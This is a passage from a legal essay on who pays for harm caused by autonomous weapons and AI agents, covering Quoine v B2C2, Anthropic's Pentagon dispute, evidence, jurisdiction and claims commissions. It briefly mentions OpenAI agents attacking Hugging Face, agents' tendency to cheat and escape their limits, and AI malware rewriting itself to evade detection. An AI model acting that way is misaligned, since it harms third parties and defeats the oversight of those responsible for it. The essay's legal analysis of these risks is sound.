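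Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Under Singapore's law, a contract is void if one party knows that the other is making a fundamental mistake about its terms. The Court of Appeal held that when programs of this kind make the contract, judges should look at what the programmer knew from writing the program up to the trade. B2C2's programmer had prepared for an abnormal market but had not known that customers would trade at that price by mistake. The court upheld the contracts and found Quoine liable for cancelling them.

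One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and his answer was that something had gone badly wrong. The majority's test favours the developers of both fleets, since neither team of engineers knew that its vehicles would misread another machine. Mance's test is less favourable to B's developer, because any sailor who had watched A's shots land wide might have recognised them as a warning.

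The majority's approach suits programs that always respond in the same way to the same input, which is how the court described the programs in that case. It would work for B's return-fire rule, which somebody wrote, but it works badly for OpenAI's agents, whose programmers had not written any plan to attack Hugging Face. In such a case, it seems better to examine what the developer knew about its agents' general tendency to cheat and to escape their limits. *Quoine* also concerned a contract, where knowledge of the mistake decides the case, whereas in negligence a developer can be liable for what it should have known.

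### Control over military uses

It is hard to hold a developer responsible for uses it has no power to prevent, and some developers have asked for that power. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked the US Department of Defense for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products it regards as a security threat.

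The courts have split. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, and that the ruling still stood in mid-November. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

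Developers have a reasonable case for limiting how the military uses their models. They know best where their models fail, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that today's models are not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. A company that supplies a model for classified work may also never learn how the military used it, so it has to set its conditions beforehand. The government also has a reasonable case against such limits. Voters can remove a government but not a supplier, and a commander cannot depend on software whose maker might object to a mission or change the model halfway through it.

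If the government wins this argument, the developer becomes harder to blame for what follows. A state that insists on deciding every lawful use, and treats the developer's influence as a danger, has taken over the choice that leads to the harm. A company that had warned the government about its model's unreliability would also meet the third condition in *Boyle*. On this view, each party should be liable for what it controlled. The navy would be liable for where it sent the fleet and which response rule it approved, and the developer for errors in training, updates it kept the power to make, and weaknesses it knew about but did not disclose.

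This rule has two problems. First, it gives companies a reason to give up control that could prevent an accident, for instance by leaving out a remote shut-off or declining to receive logs. Second, a developer retains some control even after it hands over a model and loses access to it, because training continues to shape what the model does. A court could address the first problem by counting the control that a careful developer would have kept, unless the customer had refused to allow it. That exception would protect a company in Anthropic's position.

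It would be fairer for the deploying state to pay the victim first and then settle with its supplier according to how much control each had. The owner of C's tanker should not have to study a secret contract to find out who controlled what. In the clash at sea, B would pay the owner because its officers approved the vehicles, and the developer would contribute if it never told those officers that the vehicles could not recognise a warning shot.

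### Companies in the UN text

The report of the UN expert group on autonomous weapons does not assign companies any share of responsibility. Castellanos-Jankiewicz finds this omission worrying because technology companies closely guard their commercial secrets, and wants new rules to make them liable for the weapons they build.

Defenders of the text can reply that existing law already holds the people who launch a weapon responsible, including for the precautions they take beforehand. Castellanos-Jankiewicz answers that blame becomes doubtful when a drone flies behind enemy lines without a link and nobody can check afterwards what it detected. Defenders can also say that the text belongs to a treaty between states, which can regulate their own companies. But such a treaty can make companies pay, as the nuclear conventions do by obliging governments to put the operator's liability into national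 law. The omission is therefore a choice, and the governments that would have to change it are also the developers' customers.

In a more general reply, Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that no special rules are necessary, because old, general principles such as compensation for wrongful harm can deal with AI as they dealt with earlier inventions. Lawmakers who write special rules early must guess how the technology will develop, and the largest companies tend to shape the rules to their own advantage. The suits over Hugging Face give this argument some support, since they rely on public nuisance and unfair competition, which are much older than AI agents. But LASST also relies on AB 316, which California's legislature wrote specifically for AI.

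Dickinson's argument is much weaker for weapons, because in the United States the general law of compensation is largely unavailable against military suppliers. The decisions in *Boyle* and *Koohi* bar many claims, and secrecy can defeat those that remain. A treaty could change this without creating a new kind of liability, by requiring each state either to let uninvolved third parties sue its suppliers in the ordinary way or to compensate those parties itself.

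## Why a responsible state may never pay

A or C could win a claim against a state and still receive no money. In December 1949 the International Court of Justice ordered Albania to pay Britain about £844,000 over the mines in the Corfu Channel. Albania refused, and the two governments did not settle until 1992, for $2 million.

A's claim against B could fail long before a judgment. A has to prove what happened underwater and then find a court with jurisdiction to hear the case.

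### Proving whose vehicles fired, and in what order

A first has to show that the missiles came from B's vehicles. A's own vehicles are on the seabed, along with any data they recorded. A may be able to raise some of them. A missile fragment could identify the manufacturer, but manufacturers often sell to several navies.

Software leaves other kinds of traces. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) discusses NotPetya, malicious software that did an estimated $10 billion of damage in 65 countries in 2017. When American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers in 2020, they relied on several clues together: a password-stealing routine, disk-wiping code from earlier attacks, and servers linked to a 2016 break-in at the World Anti-Doping Agency. AI could make such clues rarer. Participants in a workshop described in the Lieber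 Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026) warned that malware may now rewrite its own code to avoid detection, which would leave investigators less reused code to find. They still concluded that existing law applies to such operations.

Even if everyone agrees on who fired, the order of events may be unclear, because each fleet recorded the clash from its own position. Sound travels about 1.5 kilometres a second in seawater, so a vehicle three kilometres away detects a shot two seconds late. If the fleets' clocks also differed by a few seconds, their logs could show different fleets acting first, even if neither log had been falsified.

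Britain and Russia solved a similar problem after the Dogger Bank incident of 1904. They gave the dispute to five admirals, one from each side and three from other countries, who heard witnesses from both sides. The admirals reported within about four months, and Russia paid roughly £65,000. The inquiry worked because both governments wanted to avoid a war. If A and B also want to avoid one, they could give both logs to a joint inquiry.

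### When a navy keeps its records secret

B may prefer to withhold its logs. The International Court of Justice can ask a state for documents, but it can do little more than formally note a refusal. In *Corfu Channel*, Britain withheld naval orders as secret, and the court drew no conclusion against Britain from the refusal. In the *Bosnia Genocide* case, Serbia supplied minutes of its defence council with passages blacked out, and the court declined to demand the full text. The European Court of Human Rights was stricter in the MH17 case, where it counted Russia's silence about the crew's choice of target against Russia.

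Disclosure may not explain much either. The Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* says that an opaque system's inputs and outputs may be visible even when the steps between them can't be understood. This is less of a problem for B's return-fire rule, because somebody wrote it down. For behaviour that a system learned in training, experts could rerun the software on the recorded sonar data to see whether it fires. But they would need the exact version that was at sea, and B may have updated it since.

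### Who has to prove what

A state that asserts a fact before an international court normally has to prove it. A must therefore prove that B sank its fleet, and B must prove any armed attack it cites as justification. The scholar who devised the two-fleet example argues that the deploying state should also have to prove that its error was honest and reasonable, since that state has the training data and test results.

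The *Diallo* case of 2010 gives this argument some support. Guinea complained that the Democratic Republic of the Congo had detained and expelled a Guinean businessman without following proper procedures. The International Court of Justice observed that a claimant can seldom prove that officials failed to do something, whereas a public authority can usually produce documents showing that it did. Similarly, A cannot prove that B never tested its vehicles against a foreign fleet, but B can easily produce the records if it did.

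The burden of proof may also depend on how the court classifies a reasonable mistake. If the mistake is an excuse, B has to plead and prove it. If it means that B never broke the law, A could have to prove that B was unreasonable, and would probably fail without B's files. This is another reason to treat mistake as an excuse, although doing so would not help A identify B's vehicles.

Courts accept indirect evidence more readily when the other side controls the direct evidence. In *Corfu Channel*, the court did so because Albania controlled its own waters. A court could extend this reasoning to software that only B can inspect, but less easily to a seabed that both navies can search.

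A high standard of proof can also prevent payment. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission required "clear and convincing" evidence that a state had broken the law, but accepted weaker evidence on the amount of damage. A state can therefore prove its losses and still recover nothing, as Ethiopia did over the Eritrean shelling.

### Records made at deployment

Some of these problems would be smaller if navies had to record their decisions before an incident. Malik and colleagues describe three levels of attribution for autonomous cyber operations, each of which requires separate evidence:

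- **Technical:** forensic evidence shows which state's system acted.
- **Operational:** a deployment record identifies the unit or commander that configured and activated it.
- **Command:** the authorising commander knew, or should have known, what kind of acts the system would carry out and failed to take reasonable steps against their unlawful use.

They judge that the technical evidence is strong for both Stuxnet and NotPetya, but that no public record establishes the other two levels for either operation.

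A could attribute the sinking to B without the operational and command levels, because the vehicles belonged to B's navy. The records would be more useful for judging how careful B was, since they could show what B's officers knew about the return-fire rule when they approved it.

The deploying state writes and keeps the records, so, as Malik and colleagues acknowledge, it could meet every requirement internally and disclose nothing. They propose that the government notify a parliamentary oversight committee within 72 hours of authorising a deployment. Of the six countries whose oversight bodies they compared, only the United States has committees that could lawfully receive such a notice today, and only for some operations. The British and Australian committees can see secret material, but their statutes largely bar them from examining current operations. A government could also avoid the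 duty to notify by never making the internal finding that triggers it, so Malik and colleagues suggest attaching the duty to the authorisation. However, their proposal excludes purely defensive systems, and both A and B would describe their fleets as defensive.

Nayak and colleagues propose keeping some of the evidence outside the government by having states deposit the findings of their legal reviews of autonomous cyber weapons with the International Committee of the Red Cross within 90 days of a system becoming ready for use. This is a better safeguard, though the Red Cross depends on governments' trust and normally refuses to testify in court. A navy could also deposit a digital fingerprint of each software version, which would reveal no secrets but would let a court detect later changes.

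The paper's scoring system gives too little weight to records. It scores human control from 0 to 1, and the ability to audit the AI system's decisions makes up only a tenth of that score. An AI system with perfect marks for everything else and no surviving log would score 0.90. That is above the threshold of 0.875 in the paper's main example, where the most civilian-looking target has an 85% chance of being civilian. The paper recommends checking each component separately, but its draft treaty clause sets a requirement only for the total. A state that kept no logs could therefore satisfy one of the two conditions for escaping responsibility.

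### Finding a court that both states accept

The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both states consent, whether for a single case, in a treaty, or by a general declaration. Fewer than half of the UN's members have such a declaration in force, and Britain is the only permanent member of the Security Council that does. Many declarations have exceptions, and India's excludes disputes about hostilities and self-defence. When Pakistan sued India for shooting down a naval patrol aircraft in 1999, the court found that it had no jurisdiction, so it never decided whether India had acted lawfully.

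A has a promising argument that B failed to show due regard for other users of the sea. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea provides for compulsory settlement of such disputes, but it lets states exclude disputes about military activities. Russia and China have done so, and the United States has not joined the convention. If B has made the same exclusion, A may have no court in which to make its best argument.

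A judgment is also hard to enforce. A state that wins its case can ask the UN Security Council to enforce the judgment, but in 1986 the United States vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply with the judgment in *Nicaragua*. Nicaragua dropped its claim for compensation in 1991 without receiving any. Some states do comply. In 2022, Uganda began paying the Democratic Republic of the Congo the $325 million it owed, in annual instalments.

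### When one of the states is absent

Britain tried to collect Albania's debt from gold that had belonged to the National Bank of Albania and that German forces had taken from Rome in 1943. Italy also claimed the gold, arguing that Albania had wronged it by nationalising the bank without compensation. In the *Monetary Gold* case of 1954, the International Court of Justice refused to decide Italy's claim because it would first have had to rule on whether Albania had broken the law, and Albania had not consented to the case.

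The court applied the same rule in 1995, when Portugal sued Australia over a treaty with Indonesia about East Timor's seabed. It could not judge Australia without first deciding whether Indonesia was in East Timor lawfully. But in Nauru's case against Australia, it allowed the claim to proceed without Britain and New Zealand. A ruling against Australia might have implications for the other two, but the court did not have to decide their responsibility first.

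The rule is a serious obstacle for State C, whose tanker was hit by one of B's missiles. Suppose only A accepts the court's jurisdiction. C can argue that A breached its own duty of care, and the court can treat B's missile as a fact without deciding whether B fired lawfully. But if A is liable only for its share of the fault, the court has to weigh A's fault against B's in B's absence. A rule that makes each wrongdoer liable for the whole loss avoids this problem, which is another argument for it.

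If C can sue only B, B will plead self-defence, and the court might have to decide whether A's warning shots were an armed attack. C would reply that even if B had a right to fire at A's vehicles, it had no right to hit a neutral tanker. If the court agreed, it could decide the case without ruling on A's conduct.

The rule's limits are still disputed. Nicaragua has accused Germany of facilitating genocide in Gaza by supporting Israel, which is not a party to the case. Germany argued in 2024 that the court could not judge it without first judging Israel. In September 2026, Germany asked the judges to throw out the case, according to AFP's *Germany urges top UN court to toss out Gaza genocide case* (2026).

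### Suing a foreign state in a national court

The tanker's owner could sue in a national court, but states are generally immune from suit in each other's courts for what their armed forces do. In 1982, during the Falklands War, Argentine aircraft bombed the *Hercules*, a neutral tanker, in international waters. Its owner scuttled it with an unexploded bomb aboard. In 1989 the US Supreme Court held that Argentina was immune, because the American exception for wrongful damage covers only damage in the United States.

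State immunity has also blocked claims by victims of war crimes. In 2012 the International Court of Justice held that Italy had broken international law by letting victims of Nazi Germany's forces sue Germany in Italian courts. The court found that the gravity of the crimes did not remove Germany's immunity for acts of its armed forces during an armed conflict.

Canada makes an exception to state immunity for terrorism by states it has listed as supporters of terrorism, including Iran. Relatives of people killed on Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 used it to sue Iran in Ontario. In 2021 the court ruled that Iran had shot the plane down intentionally and that this was terrorism, and it later awarded them C$107 million. Iran did not take part in the case, so nobody contested the evidence. Canada's own forensic team found no evidence of premeditation. Victims of a clash between machines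 could not use this exception, because nobody intended the attack.

### Two airliners, two long claims

A claim can take a long time even when investigators know who fired, as the cases of Flight 752 and Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 show. The table compares the main steps in each case. Its dates come from the families' association's chronology, *The Case Timeline* (PS752 Justice); the Dutch government's *European Court of Human Rights* (2025); and the American Society of International Law (ASIL). "Aviation council" means the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization.

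| Step | Flight 752 | Flight MH17 |
|---|---|---|
| Shooting down | January 2020, 176 dead | July 2014, 298 dead |
| First case between states | July 2023, International Court of Justice | 2020, European Court of Human Rights |
| Case at the aviation council | January 2024 | March 2022 |
| Council's main decision | March 2025: it can hear the case | May 2025: Russia is responsible |
| Appeal to the International Court of Justice | April 2025, by Iran | September 2025, by Russia |

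Iran admitted after three days that its forces had fired the missiles that brought down Flight 752, and blamed human error, while Russia has always denied responsibility for MH17. Yet the case against Russia has got further, partly because investigators had better access to evidence. Bystanders photographed the MH17 launcher as it travelled through eastern Ukraine, and in 2018 investigators traced it to a Russian army unit. Flight 752 crashed in Iran, which kept the flight recorders for more than six months before sending them to France.

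The other reason is that the states had different courts available to them. Russia was a party to the European Convention on Human Rights in 2014, so the Netherlands had a court that could rule on the shootdown itself. Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and Britain had no such court for Iran. They relied on a 1971 treaty about crimes against aircraft, which required them to spend six months seeking arbitration before going to court. Iran then objected to the court's jurisdiction, which suspended the main case. In its separate appeal over the aviation council, Iran recounts the four states' complaint that it refused to negotiate and treated all matters as resolved (International Court of Justice, 2025). In March 2026 the four governments were still arguing about whether the council could hear their case.

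The rulings against Russia have not led to any payment either. The aviation council ordered Russia, Australia and the Netherlands to negotiate in good faith on full reparation. According to the European Union's twelfth-anniversary statement, *Ukraine*, Russia never answered the two notes asking it to begin, and appealed instead. ASIL reports that Russia mainly argues that the civil aviation treaty does not apply during armed conflict. Russia also disputes the standard of proof, the handling of evidence and attribution. The European Court of Human Rights has yet to decide the separate case on damages, and a 2022 Russian law forbids compliance with the court's recent judgments.

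In the meantime, the Dutch government has advanced about €16.5 million to the victims' next of kin, The Independent reported. The government's total costs from the disaster had passed €220 million by November 2026, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch government’s MH17 costs rise to €220 million as Russia delays compensation* (2026). That total covers much more than legal work, but it exceeds C's whole loss on the tanker, and few claimants could spend so much without knowing whether they would recover any of it.

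The most useful ruling for the families of Flight 752 may be one against the airline. Particle.news' *Canada Marks Six Years Since PS752 With Renewed Push for Accountability* reports that Ontario's highest court upheld the airline's liability for full compensation. Under the treaty on airline liability, a carrier can cap what it owes only by proving that it was not negligent, and the airline could not prove that it had been careful enough in letting the flight depart. The same reversal of the burden of proof would help A against B. It worked against the airline, even though the airline had fired nothing, because the airline had no immunity.

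### Claims commissions

States can avoid some of these obstacles by creating a special body to decide many claims at once. Eritrea and Ethiopia did this in the peace agreement that ended their war in 2000. Their commission heard claims from both sides, which suits a clash where each state blames the other. It finished in 2009 and awarded about $174 million to Ethiopia and $164 million to Eritrea, but neither state is publicly known to have paid.

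One of the commission's awards is relevant to autonomous weapons. According to the Oxford Political Review, the commission awarded Ethiopia $1.5 million for deaths and injuries from landmines, and did not accept that responsibility ended because the mines kept working without human oversight. But the peace agreement excluded claims arising from the use of force unless they involved IHL violations. If A and B copied that clause, it could exclude A's claim for its fleet, since the sinking broke no rule of IHL.

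The compensation mechanism for Ukraine is being built without Russia's consent. A register of damage, established in 2023, records the claims, and a convention signed in December 2025 will create a commission to decide them. According to Kyiv Post's *Ireland Joins First 5 Nations to Ratify Ukraine Claims Commission*, people had submitted more than 150,000 claims by early May 2026, and five of the required 25 states had ratified the convention by mid-May. A fund to pay the awards is planned but does not exist. *War compensations for Ukrainians* (Naiduk, 2026) reported in September that no Ukrainian had yet received compensation.

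The commission that handled claims from Iraq's invasion of Kuwait had paid out about $52 billion by 2022. It could do so because the Security Council had given it a share of Iraq's oil revenue. Such a commission needs control of the debtor's money as well as good procedures, and no one is likely to get that control in a dispute about a few sunken vehicles. It would be more realistic for A and B to set up a small claims body, and deposit money with it, before they sailed.

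### Whether the gap is in the rules or in their enforcement

Pacholska argues that AI creates no special gap in state responsibility, and that the real difficulties come from older uncertainties in international humanitarian law, such as how to treat honest mistakes. This is largely right as an account of the rules. A government is still responsible when its navy deploys a weapon that acts alone, and A can make a complete legal argument against B without any new doctrine about machines.

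The airliner cases support this position too. People fired the missiles in both, and compensation has still taken years. Nayak and colleagues found a similar problem in eleven cyber operations that governments had attributed to states, where the technical evidence was comparatively strong but legal consequences and compensation were almost absent. Their findings are a better argument for courts and evidence than for the new treaty rule they propose.

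The only real gap in the rules is that an innocent state may have no right to compensation for harm caused by a reasonable mistake. For most other claims, the gap in deploying states' accountability is a failure of enforcement. Autonomous systems can widen that gap, and those who deny a gap in state responsibility give this too little weight. Investigators can question a crew after a human attack, and soldiers sometimes talk, but after a clash between machines most of the evidence may be in the accused state's own software and logs. A state can therefore be responsible under every rule without anyone being able to prove a claim against it in a court with jurisdiction.
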